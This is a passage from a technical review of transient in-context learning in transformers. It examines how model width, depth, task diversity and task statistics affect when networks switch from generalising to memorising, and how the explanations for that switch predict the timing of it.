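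Anand and colleagues also tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop after a chosen number of steps. The network then memorised common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones. Both strategies fitted in one network, so a lack of room can't have been the only reason structural ICL disappeared in ordinary training. The result also depended on the network's history. A purely Bayesian account doesn't predict this, because an ideal learner's final beliefs depend on the data and not on earlier resets. However, Anand and colleagues searched for the reset schedule that gave the best combination of strategies. Much longer training after the last reset would be needed to tell whether the combination is stable or structural ICL is still fading slowly.

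## Varying model width and depth

The network that kept both strategies after temporary forgetting had room for them, but a narrower one might not. Varying network size tests this directly. If the strategies compete for room, a wider network should keep the transient solution longer, whereas if a capacity limit explains the transient solution, a wider network should lose it or keep it only at higher task diversity.

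A wider residual stream could reduce competition between circuits, because two random directions in a space of $D$ dimensions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt D$. Increasing the embedding size from 64 to 512 lowers this overlap from 0.125 to 0.044, so the squared interference between two circuits that write in unrelated directions falls eightfold. This is only a guide, because training can move the circuits into directions that overlap more or less than random ones.

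The two predictions also apply at different task diversities. If a network can already store every training task, raising its capacity limit has no effect, so varying its width tests only the competition explanation. Near the limit, the two effects could cancel each other out. A full test therefore needs a grid of widths and task diversities. It must also account for memorisation speed, because a wider network may memorise faster and so lose the transient solution sooner, whether or not it is near its capacity limit.

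### Embedding size and depth in the Omniglot task

In 2023, Singh and colleagues varied the depth of their Omniglot transformers and found no consistent effect. ICL faded at a roughly similar rate at every depth, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than a 12-layer one. Extra layers add MLPs that can store labels, but they all write to a residual stream of the same width. If the residual stream is the scarce resource, depth shouldn't protect ICL. The result is compatible with competition but supports it only weakly, because no rival explanation clearly predicts that depth would help.

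Wider networks, which had larger embeddings, reached higher ICL peaks and then lost ICL more slowly. Width might have reduced competition between ICL and IWL, or it might have made networks better at ICL without changing the competition. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data that only one strategy could solve. The ICL-only runs used the random 0 and 1 labels of the ICL test, and the IWL-only runs used contexts without the query's class, as in the IWL test. Larger embeddings consistently improved IWL but not ICL, so the researchers concluded that width had protected ICL by reducing competition.

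The control runs are evidence against the explanation that only the speed of memorisation determines when a network loses ICL. Wider networks memorised more easily, so under that explanation they should have lost ICL sooner, but they kept it longer. They also had higher IWL accuracy on the ordinary training data. Extra capacity for both strategies would explain both results.

But the ICL-only runs used two labels, while the ordinary task has 1,600. A network may need more width to copy any of 1,600 labels cleanly than to copy one of two. A fairer control would use all 1,600 labels and reassign them at random in every sequence.

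Accuracy could also hide an improvement in ICL. Suppose that three of the eight context images match the query and that an attention head scores each of them $\beta$ higher than the other five. The share of attention that goes to the wrong images is

$$\frac{5}{3e^{\beta}+5},$$

which is 1.1 per cent at $\beta = 5$ and 0.15 per cent at $\beta = 7$. The network would copy the right label in both cases. If the small leak is what makes stored labels better in the long run, as Singh and colleagues suspect, a wider network with sharper attention would have less reason to abandon ICL. Comparing the loss of the ICL-only networks would test this better than comparing their accuracy.

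With two random starts per setting, "no consistent effect" on ICL is also compatible with a modest effect. It is reasonable to infer that competition was reduced, but supporting that inference requires measuring the interference directly, or at least widening the residual stream while keeping the internal sizes of the attention heads and MLPs fixed.

Widening only the MLPs may have the opposite effect. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a weaker complexity penalty for wider MLPs, and in their formula a weaker penalty makes the crossover happen earlier if the other constants stay the same. Transient generalisation still appeared at moderate task diversities across their settings. "A wider network" is therefore too vague for these tests, because a wider shared channel could preserve the early solution, while a larger memory could hasten the late one.

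Adding width can't eliminate every transient solution. Turnbull and Simon found one in kernel regression, which is the mathematical limit of infinitely wide networks trained so that their internal features barely change, so a shortage of width can't be the cause there. Their result concerns regression, though, and doesn't settle what causes the fading in the Omniglot experiments.

### Telling a capacity limit from slow memorisation

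A network that hasn't memorised its tasks by the end of training may be unable to memorise them or just slow to do so. Nguyen and Reddy call a network capacity-constrained if the integral $I_K(\infty)$, which adds up the MLP's remaining error $c_1$ over all of training, is infinite.

To apply the criterion, they trained MLPs alone on the item-label pairs, with the same settings as in the transformer, and summed $c_1$ over training. Three random starts gave almost identical curves. The transition from memorising to generalising, which they attribute to learning speed, occurred at about 10,000 pairs.

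Their conclusion that the MLP had enough capacity to memorise every set of pairs is plausible based on size alone. The MLP, with hidden layers of 512 units, has at least 290,000 weights, while the largest set contained 50,000 binary labels. But they report near-perfect memorisation only for sets of up to 10,000 pairs, so for the largest sets the conclusion probably depends on how the error would have continued to fall.

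The tail matters because an infinite integral doesn't always mean a lack of capacity. Take a single weight that produces the correct label's logit $\phi$, with a loss of $e^{-\phi}$. Gradient descent gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = e^{-\phi}, \qquad \phi = \log(1+t).$$

The remaining error is about $1/(1+t)$, which goes to zero, but its integral grows without bound as $\log(1+t)$. The criterion classifies this model as capacity-constrained even though it learns its label perfectly in the limit.

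Adding depth changes the answer. If three equal weights multiply to give the logit, then $d\phi/dt = 3\phi^{4/3}e^{-\phi}$, and from any positive starting value $\phi_0$,

$$\int e^{-\phi}\,dt = \int_{\phi_0}^{\infty}\frac{d\phi}{3\phi^{4/3}} = \phi_0^{-1/3}.$$

The integral is now finite, although both models can store the same single label. Convergence can therefore depend both on how a network learns and on how much it can store. Nguyen and Reddy point out that the data can also make the integral diverge. If some pairs are common and many are very rare, the rare ones can dominate the loss and remain unmemorised.

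A finite version of the criterion is more useful for an actual experiment. With 100 items in the context and an initial $\beta$ of zero, ICL requires the integral to reach about 251. The single-weight model would take roughly $10^{54}$ units of time to get there, so it makes no practical difference that its integral is infinite. The useful questions are whether the integral reaches the required value within the planned run and, separately, whether the network can fit all the labels if it trains for much longer.

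Capacity and speed both predict that a wider MLP needs more pairs before ICL appears, so a width sweep alone would not separate them here. A higher capacity limit raises that threshold directly, while faster memorisation raises it by shrinking the integral. Since the integral grows as about $K^{0.7}$, a wider MLP that halved it at every $K$ would raise the threshold by a factor of $2^{1/0.7}$, or about 2.7. Training the MLP alone at each width would show whether capacity or memorisation speed had changed. Nguyen and Reddy report only one width.

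### The size of the task vector

The clearest evidence for a capacity limit comes from a reduced model of memorisation in the Markov task. Gibson and colleagues traced how their two-layer transformer carries out 2-Mem, the strategy of recognising a training chain from its transitions. The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence to produce what they call a task vector, which identifies the chain. The second MLP then combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state.

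They then built a network that contains only these operations. With $x_i$ for the state at position $i$, $v_n$ for the task vector and $z_n$ for the output logits,

$$v_n = \big\langle \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_{i+1},x_i)\big\rangle_{i<n}, \qquad z_n = \mathrm{MLP}_2(x_n, v_n).$$

The first MLP is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Fixed averaging replaces the attention layers, so the network can't form the circuit that the transformer uses for 2-Gen, the strategy of counting transitions in the context. Without competition from that circuit, the limits of the memorising circuit can be measured alone. Gibson and colleagues searched for the number of chains above which memorising no longer gave the network a lower training loss than the ideal 2-Gen predictor.

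| Change to the reduced model | Effect on the number of chains |
|---|---|
| Longer task vector, below 100 components | Rises roughly exponentially |
| Decoder with one hidden layer instead of two | Falls about tenfold |
| Encoder with two hidden layers instead of one | Almost none |

The 100 components correspond to the 100 entries of a ten-state transition matrix. The exponential description is approximate, since the rise became steeper above about 60 components.

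Thirteen components with two distinguishable values each could label 8,192 chains, more than the roughly 7,000 at which the full transformer is estimated to stop memorising, so labelling alone can't explain why so many components are needed. Turning each label into the right transition probabilities is harder, and the model must do it from a noisy average over a finite sequence. This agrees with the strong effect of decoder depth. Gibson and colleagues likewise place the main bottleneck in the decoder, with the length of the task vector as a further constraint.

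These results suggest that widening the full transformer's residual stream should let memorisation replace 2-Gen at higher task diversities, as the capacity-limit explanation predicts. Width had the opposite, protective effect in Omniglot, but that result is compatible with this prediction because the Omniglot networks could already memorise their classes when the data required it. However, Gibson and colleagues do not report varying the full transformer's width to see how its upper threshold changes.

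The reduced model's limits don't transfer directly to the full transformer. The reduced model needed two hidden layers in the decoder to memorise thousands of chains, and with one it memorised only about a hundred. The full transformer has one hidden layer in its second MLP, yet its estimated limit is about 7,000 chains. The transformer must therefore have some advantage that the reduction removed. Each run of the reduced model also stopped at 400,000 steps, so slow learning could be mistaken for a capacity limit. Longer runs near the threshold, or a version of the convergence test, would help to distinguish the two.

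A wider model can also generalise in a new way. When the task vector had about 100 components or more and the training chains were very diverse, the reduced model could extract the transition statistics from the vector and match 2-Gen without the usual circuit. The full transformer did something similar when Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average uniformly and set the embedding size to about 100. A wide network that keeps generalising may therefore have switched to a different generalising circuit, which a behavioural test would not reveal.

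Depth can determine which solutions are possible. A one-layer transformer in the Markov task showed neither 2-Gen nor 2-Mem, since both need one layer to pair neighbouring states and another to combine the pairs. One attention layer is enough in the classification task of Nguyen and Reddy because each item comes with its label already attached. Removing a layer can therefore eliminate a switch between solutions without providing evidence about competition between them.

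### Why the switch stops at high task diversity

In regression, Carroll and colleagues found that transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, the memorising predictor, while those trained on 362 or more stayed at ridge. If limited capacity is the reason, the network must be unable to approximate dMMSE well enough to beat ridge at about 256 tasks. Storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, because 256 tasks of eight numbers each take up 2,048 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. But the network also has to compare every task with the context and weight the tasks correctly, which might be much harder for a network with two layers.

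Three smaller architectures, with fewer heads, narrower layers or both, had slightly lower thresholds. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that capacity may be somewhat involved. The small size of the drop is important because halving all the widths of a transformer removes about three quarters of its weights, so a limit proportional to the number of weights would fall to about a quarter.

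Two of the other causes Carroll and colleagues suggested are also uncertain. Too little training could leave a network at ridge, but at 256 tasks the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 29,700 of 150,000, with most of the run still to come. The network might also lose its ability to change. In earlier experiments on a similar transformer, many internal weights collapsed towards zero late in training, and they suspect this could block the move to dMMSE.

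Raventós and colleagues used a transformer with eight layers and an embedding size of 128, while Carroll and colleagues used one with two layers and an embedding size of 512. The deeper model's threshold was roughly a hundred times as high, although both groups trained on similar numbers of sequences. This hints that depth deserves more attention, but the gap can't be attributed to depth because the noise in the data, the batch size and the number of steps also differed. Varying only the number of layers in the regression task would be a simple way to test whether depth matters there, as decoder depth does in the Markov model.

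### Keeping the learning speed fixed

A wider network also learns at a different speed even if the learning rate stays the same, which complicates every width comparison. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate $r$ at each step. If a unit reads $D$ inputs of typical size 1 and all its weights move in the direction that reduces the loss, its output changes by about $rD$. At the peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ that Singh and colleagues used, this change is about 0.02 for an embedding size of 64 and 0.15 for 512. Because the wider network takes much larger effective steps, the best learning rate for one width may be too high or too low for another.

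Width could also change which solution forms first just by changing the starting weights. Experimenters usually shrink these weights as width grows, with a variance of $1/D$, to keep the outputs of each layer at the same scale. In the model of Nguyen and Reddy, ICL takes time proportional to $e^{-\beta_0}$ to form, so lowering the initial matching strength $\beta_0$ by 1 makes it take 2.7 times as long. Gibson and colleagues found that a larger initial scale made a similar matching parameter grow substantially faster in a simplified transformer.

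Width-scaling rules are designed to remove these differences. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed the best known one, the maximal update parametrisation (μP). It adjusts the learning rates and starting weights so that one training step changes the activity inside the network by about the same amount at every width. A learning rate tuned on a narrow network then works for a wide one. The table shows what changes under Adam when every layer and attention head becomes eight times as wide.

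| Setting | Common practice | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden weights | Unchanged | Divided by 8 |
| Learning rate of input embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Learning rate of output weights | Unchanged | Divided by 8 |
| Typical starting size of output weights | Divided by $\sqrt 8$ | Divided by 8 |
| Divisor of attention scores | Multiplied by $\sqrt 8$ | Multiplied by 8 |

No study of transient solutions appears to have used a rule for adjusting the learning rate to model width. Singh and colleagues describe a single learning-rate schedule and don't mention tuning it separately for each width, so their result doesn't separate the effects of capacity and learning speed.

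μP doesn't guarantee that two circuits keep the same relative speed, particularly in narrow networks, and it doesn't cover changes in depth, which need rules of their own. The single-strategy runs can check the first point. An experimenter would train ICL-only and IWL-only networks at each width under μP and compare their learning curves. If those curves coincide but ICL still fades more slowly in wider networks on the ordinary data, reduced competition becomes the most likely reason. If the difference in fading disappears, the original result probably came from learning speed.

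## Changing the number and the statistics of the training tasks

An experimenter can also change the training tasks rather than the network. Most studies vary the number of tasks, which is easy and has a large effect. But nearly every explanation predicts that effect, so a newer kind of experiment keeps the number fixed and changes the statistics of the tasks.

### Classes, drawings and common characters

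In 2023, Singh and colleagues enlarged an Omniglot training set in two ways, by adding classes and by adding drawings of each class. With the number of classes fixed, increasing the drawings per class from 10 to 15 to 20 raised the peak of in-context learning (ICL) but made its decline steeper. Adding classes also raised the peak but made the decline gentler.

A further experiment compared two training sets of 256,000 image-label pairs each. One had 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each, and the other had 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with more classes. With 160 drawings per class, it did worse than in the ordinary run with 1,600 classes and 20 drawings each, so extra variation within a class helps only up to a point.

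The total number of pairs therefore can't determine how fast the fade happens. Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes slow the fade because each class appears less often. At any given step, a network with 12,800 classes has seen each one an eighth as often as a network with 1,600.

Harder matching may also contribute. The researchers made extra images by rotating and flipping the originals. A square image has eight such versions, so the two sets probably contained the same images grouped differently. With 160 drawings per class, the match in the context could be a rotated or mirrored version of the query, which would make copying its label less reliable and give stored labels a larger advantage. Training networks on ICL alone with each set would show how much harder the matching had become.

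The word-vector version of the task had 3,200 classes of five vectors each, or 16,000 pairs, compared with 32,000 in the standard Omniglot set. ICL peaked lower and faded sooner, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the smaller dataset. But the word-vector set also had twice as many classes, which should have slowed the fade. The inputs differ in too many other ways for this to count as a contradiction.

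In real data, a few items are common and most are rare. Singh and colleagues imitated this with a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ has a probability proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, ICL peaked much later than with equally common classes and then faded slowly. With $\alpha = 2$, ICL never appeared.

The kinetic explanation accounts for all of this. With 1,600 classes and $\alpha = 2$, the ten most common classes supply 94 per cent of the queries, so memorising ten labels removes most of the error before ICL can form. With $\alpha = 1$, the 30 most common classes supply half the queries, and memorising them slows ICL from forming but doesn't stop it. The rarest classes appear about an eighth as often as they would in a uniform distribution, so their errors last longest and continue to support ICL. The regret account of Bryan Chan and colleagues also predicts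 the slow fade, because common classes should switch to stored labels before rare ones, but it doesn't explain why ICL should form late.

### From direct memorising to lasting ridge

In regression, Carroll and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 32,768 tasks. With very few tasks, the networks went directly to dMMSE. With six or eight, the loss on new tasks dipped only part of the way towards ridge's level. Ridge was fully transient between 16 and 128 tasks, where the loss on new tasks fell towards ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. With 182 or 256 tasks, the loss rose only part of the way to dMMSE's level, and from 362 tasks upwards the networks stayed at ridge until training ended.

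The lower end of this range may have a geometric cause. Each task vector has eight components, and a set of $M$ tasks varies around its mean in at most $M-1$ directions. With fewer than nine tasks, there is at least one direction in which the training tasks don't vary. In the kernel theory of Turnbull and Simon, the early solution can't follow a new task along such a direction, which would explain the partial dips at six and eight tasks. The Bayesian explanation of Carroll and colleagues also predicts the direct path to dMMSE at the lowest task diversities.

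Raventós and colleagues had already described the upper end in 2023 as a threshold for the emergence of ICL. More training data moved the network towards dMMSE below the threshold and towards ridge above it. The threshold was $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks for their eight-layer transformer and about 2,900 for a smaller one with four layers. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while extra layers or a larger embedding raised it. A threshold such as 362 or $2^{14}$ therefore applies to one training set-up, not to the regression task in general.

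### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Park and colleagues drew a phase diagram of the Markov task, showing the network's dominant strategy for each number of chains and training steps. They identified the strategies with the shuffling test and the test for memorised chains, then checked the result against the four ideal predictors. The network memorised when there were few chains and used 2-Gen when there were many. With intermediate numbers, it began with a memorising strategy, moved to 2-Gen and slowly returned to memorising. After 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly as the number of training chains reached about 64, and above that number it was almost as low as the error on the training chains.

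They also fitted each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four predictors, using only sequences from the training chains. The fitted weights correctly predicted the later rise in error on new chains. The rise therefore comes from a growing share of 2-Mem in the mixture rather than from a general decline in the network.

The boundaries moved when Park and colleagues increased the embedding size from 64 to 256. The network then needed about $2^{10}$ chains before it used 2-Gen, 16 times as many as before. They saw no reason why a wider network could not carry out 2-Gen, and concluded that it memorised faster. Width had the opposite effect in the Omniglot experiments, where wider networks kept ICL for longer, but the result here concerns whether the generalising solution appears at all, not how long it lasts.

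With two states instead of ten, 2-Gen hardly ever appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to easier memorising. Another possible reason is that recalling training chains and counting transitions become almost equivalent. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so 2,048 chains cover the unit square of possible values with gaps of about 0.02. A context of 512 states is only enough to estimate each probability to within about 0.03. Recalling the nearest training chains would then predict a new chain about as well as counting its transitions. The number of training tasks therefore doesn't by itself measure how densely they cover the range of possible tasks.

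The two thresholds that Gibson and colleagues found divide their own phase diagram as follows:

| Number of chains | Strategies in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, 2-Mem |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen |

2-Gen depends on an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off which states followed them. To locate the lower threshold, they score how strongly the second attention layer does this and count the generalising circuit as formed if the score ever passes 0.45. The circuit never forms below the threshold. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the random start, as in Nguyen and Reddy's classification task. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed the circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

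The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network that still generalises might memorise later. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay between the appearance of 2-Gen and the point where the training loss fell below the lowest that 2-Gen can achieve, which requires memorising. This delay grew increasingly steeply with the number of chains, and the fitted curve becomes infinite near 7,000 chains. A second estimate uses the fraction of chains that the network eventually memorises, which fell once there were more than about 256 chains. A straight line through these results reaches zero near 5,000 chains.

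Generalisation appears never to fade when there are more than roughly 5,000 to 7,000 chains. Carroll and colleagues found that the ridge solution lasted at 362 tasks, but that figure is not comparable because their runs ended at 150,000 steps, so they could not have seen a later switch.

### Why counting tasks settles little

The explanations agree about these patterns because each extra task makes memorising harder without changing the generalising method. Memorising more tasks may require larger weights, use more of the network's limited storage, take longer to learn or be more complex. In each case, the network switches to memorising later or not at all. The underfitting explanation makes the same prediction, because larger samples of tasks are closer to a normal distribution.

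*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a theoretical study, follows a simplified learner through training. The training loss always falls, but the test loss rises with few training tasks and falls steadily with many.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) obtains a similar pattern from Bayesian learning, for documents generated from a mixture of topics. The specialised solution, which learns the particular training topics, has an excess loss of roughly

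$$\frac{\text{parameters of the data-generating process}}{2\times\text{training tokens}},$$

so doubling the number of topics doubles the data it needs for the same accuracy. Above a threshold number of topics, the in-context solution appears first, lasts for a period that lengthens with task diversity, and then gives way.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, with one that learns its features. As the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192, the gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks narrowed for both. The kernel learner lost accuracy on the training tasks as its gap narrowed, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones. This difference is more informative than the narrowing, and many studies that vary task diversity could report it with no extra work.

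Turnbull and Simon reproduced the diversity pattern without any memorising phase. They trained networks with fixed random features on 1 to 1,024 regression tasks and usually stopped training once the network had learned the components up to degree three. With up to four tasks, the error on new tasks stayed close to dMMSE's. It approached ridge's level as the number of tasks grew, and levelled off at around 64. These networks had not formed a generalising circuit or trained for long enough to learn the higher-degree components. More tasks helped because the average and spread of the training tasks came closer to those of the full distribution.

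Most sweeps over the number of tasks also change the number of sequences per task. In the standard runs of Raventós and colleagues, the network always saw 128 million sequences in total, so it saw two million per task with 64 tasks but only about 3,900 with 32,768. A network may keep generalising because there are many tasks or because it has seen few sequences from each one. Repeating a sweep with the number of sequences per task held constant would separate these explanations, although the runs with many tasks would then take far longer.

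### Changing the statistics of 256 tasks

Turnbull and Simon avoid the problem by training every transformer on 256 tasks. This lets them test their theory's prediction that removing the tasks' departures from a normal distribution delays memorisation.

They focused on fourth-order statistics, which kurtosis measures. The kurtosis along a direction in task space is the average fourth power of the tasks' positions along it, scaled so that their variance is 1. This average is 3 for a normal distribution. For 256 random draws, it is typically about 0.3 above or below 3, and the difference varies between directions.

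The experiment used three kinds of task set, all adjusted to have a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. The control set was otherwise an ordinary random sample. For the other two, Turnbull and Simon took 128 vectors and added the negative of each one to the set, which made the skewness zero. A numerical optimiser then adjusted the vectors until the fourth-order deviations were almost zero in one set and 30 per cent of their starting size in the other. This was possible because 128 vectors contain 1,024 adjustable numbers, while the fourth-order statistics in eight dimensions have only 330 distinct entries.

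All the transformers first approached the ridge solution. Those trained on the control set then memorised their tasks. Those trained on sets with reduced fourth-order deviations also memorised, but later, and those trained on sets with almost no such deviations kept generalising for all 300,000 steps. The number of tasks was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference. The theory had predicted the order of the three outcomes, which is stronger evidence for it than a curve fitted to the results afterwards would be.

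The control set differed from the mirrored sets in more than one statistic, which makes the comparison between them harder to interpret. The control set was not mirrored, so it had skewness as well as its full kurtosis. The optimiser also pushed the sixth-order statistics of the mirrored sets towards zero. In the kernel theory, removing skewness improves the early solution itself, so that with 16 examples in the context the learner can recover about 85 per cent of a new task on average instead of 64 per cent. Comparing the two mirrored sets with each other is better because they had the same symmetry and the same sixth-order target. Transformers trained on those two sets also behaved as predicted.

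In a second, more extreme test of the argument, Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on four tasks with three components each, again with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network began to generalise after about a million sequences and had still not memorised the four tasks after nearly a billion.

This shows that a learner can generalise from very few tasks, but it is weak evidence about what causes memorisation. Four vectors that meet those conditions must form a regular tetrahedron, which is strongly skewed, so the network had plenty of higher-order structure to learn from. It probably kept generalising because fixed features learn such structure very slowly, especially with the 96-example contexts used here. A transformer would probably not behave this way, since Carroll and colleagues' networks went directly to dMMSE when they had very few tasks.

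### Replies and further controls

The other explanations might also account for this result, though norm pressure is the least likely to, because these transformers had no weight decay. A limit on the number of tasks a network can store would affect all three sets equally, since each contains 256 tasks, but evenly spread tasks might be harder to store or to recognise. An experimenter could test whether they are harder to recognise by training separate networks to identify which of the 256 tasks produced a given context. If the networks learned all three sets equally fast, difficulty in recognising tasks would be an unlikely cause.

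The result is consistent with the kinetic explanation, since the switch should come later if the altered statistics slow memorisation. But that explanation didn't predict that kurtosis would matter, and it may need the kernel theory to supply the learning speeds. The experiment also doesn't test whether memorising replaces a separate generalising circuit or adds to an unfinished solution, a point on which the two accounts still differ.

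A Bayesian could reply that the altered tasks shrink the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon found that dMMSE's error on new tasks differed only slightly between the task sets, but the Bayesian formula uses the gap on the training tasks. In the earlier example with a crossover at 19,800 examples, that gap would have to shrink by nearly two thirds to triple the crossover time.

Wurgaft and colleagues' version of the Bayesian explanation, in which compressed file size measures complexity, has a further problem. A mirrored set of 256 vectors should compress better, because 128 vectors and an instruction to reverse their signs are enough to reproduce it. With equal loss gaps, the formula then predicts earlier memorisation for mirrored sets, but the transformers memorised them later. This is an objection only to file size as a measure of complexity, since the local learning coefficient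 (LLC) might behave differently.

The simplest control is a mirrored set with its natural kurtosis left in place, which would separate the effect of symmetry from that of the fourth-order statistics. Another is to choose sets with equal loss gaps but different kurtosis. Ridge and dMMSE have exact formulas, so an experimenter can compute the gap for many candidate sets before training. If the delay remained, the loss gap could not be its cause.

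The most decisive control would test whether the number of tasks or their statistics matters more to how soon transformers memorise them. One group of transformers would train on 256 ordinary tasks, which they are known to memorise within 300,000 steps, and another on 128 mirrored tasks with the fourth-order deviations removed. Explanations based on storage or file size predict that the smaller set will be memorised sooner. The Bayesian explanation generally predicts the same, because the loss gap is normally larger with fewer tasks. The underfitting explanation predicts that the transformers trained on 128 tasks will generalise for longer.

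## Measuring how the time of the switch scales

Measuring how much extra tasks delay the switch could separate the explanations better than checking only whether they delay it. If the switch time $t$ grows as a power of the task diversity $M$, so that $t \propto M^{\alpha}$, doubling the number of tasks multiplies the time by $2^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the slope of a log-log plot of $t$ against $M$. Two explanations that both predict a later switch may predict different exponents, or a slope that changes with $M$.

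It also matters which quantity a researcher measures. The onset is the time when the early solution forms, the fade is the time when the late solution replaces it, and the threshold is the task diversity above which the early solution forms. An explanation of transience has to predict the fade correctly, but most published scaling measurements are of the onset and the threshold.

### Dating the switch

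Carroll and colleagues record the training step at which a network's loss on new tasks is lowest. This method needs no formula for the late solution, but it marks when performance on new tasks starts to decline, not when the network crosses over to the late solution. Because every loss curve has a lowest point, the method also gives a step even for runs with no switch.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
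|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 46 | 3,300 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |
| 512 | 34,400 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 |

The networks with 512 and 1,024 tasks never switched away from ridge, so their entries are not switch times. The jump between 46 and 64 tasks is also suspicious, because a loss curve can be almost flat around its lowest point, and a small fluctuation can then move that point by thousands of steps.

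Gibson and colleagues use a stricter criterion for the Markov task, a training loss below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor. It rarely gives a false alarm, but it requires an exact formula for the best generalising predictor. A real network also implements 2-Gen slightly imperfectly, so it must memorise enough to compensate before it meets the criterion.

On the Flip test of Singh and colleagues, the natural definition of the crossover is the point where accuracy falls below 0.5 after its peak. The peak matters because an untrained network that guesses between the two labels in the context also scores 0.5. Networks in which ICL never dominates have no crossover.

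These criteria can give different exponents for the same runs. In the earlier worked example, the late solution's share of the output at step $t$ is $\sigma(0.0005\,t - 5)$, and the early solution takes a few hundred steps to form. Suppose quadrupling the number of tasks raises the 5 to 20 and changes nothing else.

| Criterion | Original run | Four times the tasks | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
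| Best score on new tasks | 2,570 | 8,550 | 0.87 |
| Late solution has 10% of the output | 5,610 | 35,610 | 1.33 |
| Late solution has 50% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1.00 |
| Late solution has 90% | 14,390 | 44,390 | 0.81 |

The late solution's share takes about 8,800 steps to climb from 10 to 90 per cent in both runs, although their midpoints are 30,000 steps apart. If the climb had stretched in proportion to the midpoint, the last three rows would have had the same exponent. An experimenter can check for proportional stretching by dividing each run's time axis by its midpoint. If the curves then coincide, the percentage used to define the switch changes only the constant in front of the power law.

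### What each explanation predicts

With learning rate $r$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the simplest form of norm pressure shrinks the early solution's weights as $e^{-r\lambda t}$, with no support from the loss. If the early solution starts $A$ times as strong as the late one, the switch comes at

$$t = \frac{\log A}{r\lambda}.$$

Halving the weight decay doubles the time to the switch. Task diversity affects this time only through the logarithm, so if doubling the number of tasks halves the late solution's starting strength, the switch happens only $0.69/(r\lambda)$ steps later.

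Usually, though, the loss does maintain the early solution until memorisation has removed most of the remaining error. A small extension of the model of Nguyen and Reddy shows what this does to the scaling. Let $w$ be the strength of the attention head, $\phi$ the logit from memory, and $\varepsilon$ the speed at which the memory learns compared with the head:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e^{-(\phi+w)} - \lambda w, \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = \varepsilon\, e^{-(\phi+w)} .$$

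If $\varepsilon$ is small, the two terms in the first equation nearly cancel, so $e^{-(\phi+w)} \approx \lambda w$ and the memory grows at the rate $\varepsilon\lambda w$. Solving for $w$ gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx -\varepsilon\lambda\,\frac{w^2}{1+w}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the head takes about 241,000 units of time to weaken from 5 to 1. Without support from the loss, it would take only 1,600. Both times are proportional to $1/\lambda$, so measuring how the time scales with $\lambda$ would not show whether weight decay acts alone or is limited by the speed of memorisation. Changing $\varepsilon$, which sets that speed, would show this, because halving it doubles the longer time and does not affect the shorter one.

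In the kinetic explanation, the time at which the transient solution fades scales with the time the network needs to memorise its tasks. The theory doesn't determine the exponent, which depends on the memorising part of the network and must be measured separately.

The Bayesian crossover condition of Carroll and colleagues says that the learner changes its preference when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{complexity gap}}{\text{loss gap}} .$$

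With a complexity gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right side is 5,000 and $n$ is about 54,500 examples. Halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles $n$, to about 116,700. Near these values, the crossover grows as the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap, raised to the power 1.1. If doubling the number of tasks doubled the complexity gap and also halved the loss gap, the crossover would come at about 248,500 examples, so it would grow as the number of tasks to the power 2.2. In Wurgaft and colleagues' version, a further constant for diminishing returns also scales the exponent, doubling it when the constant is 0.5. The exponent therefore tests the theory only if the constant is estimated from something other than the switch times.

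A capacity limit gives no constant exponent. If the network can memorise at most $M_{\max}$ tasks, the switch time should grow without bound as task diversity approaches that number, for example as

$$t \propto (M_{\max} - M)^{-\gamma}.$$

On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve is $\gamma M/(M_{\max}-M)$. With a limit of $M_{\max} = 7{,}000$ tasks and $\gamma = 2$, the slope is 0.33 at 1,000 tasks, 2 at 3,500 and 18 at 6,300. A curve that keeps steepening therefore suggests a limit, although in the Bayesian explanation a loss gap that shrinks very quickly could produce a similar curve.

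Under the underfitting explanation, the timing of the fade depends on how many examples the learner needs for the higher-degree components. Turnbull and Simon estimate that it needs $J^2d^2/2$ examples for the degree-three component, where each context contains $J$ examples of $d$ components. They get this by counting the quadratic components that the learner picks up first. The same kind of count would put the degree-five component after about $(Jd)^4/24$ examples. With seven examples of five components, the degree-three component would take about 610 examples and the degree-five component about 62,500. The second figure is only a rough extension of their argument, but it suggests that longer contexts should delay memorising much more than generalising.

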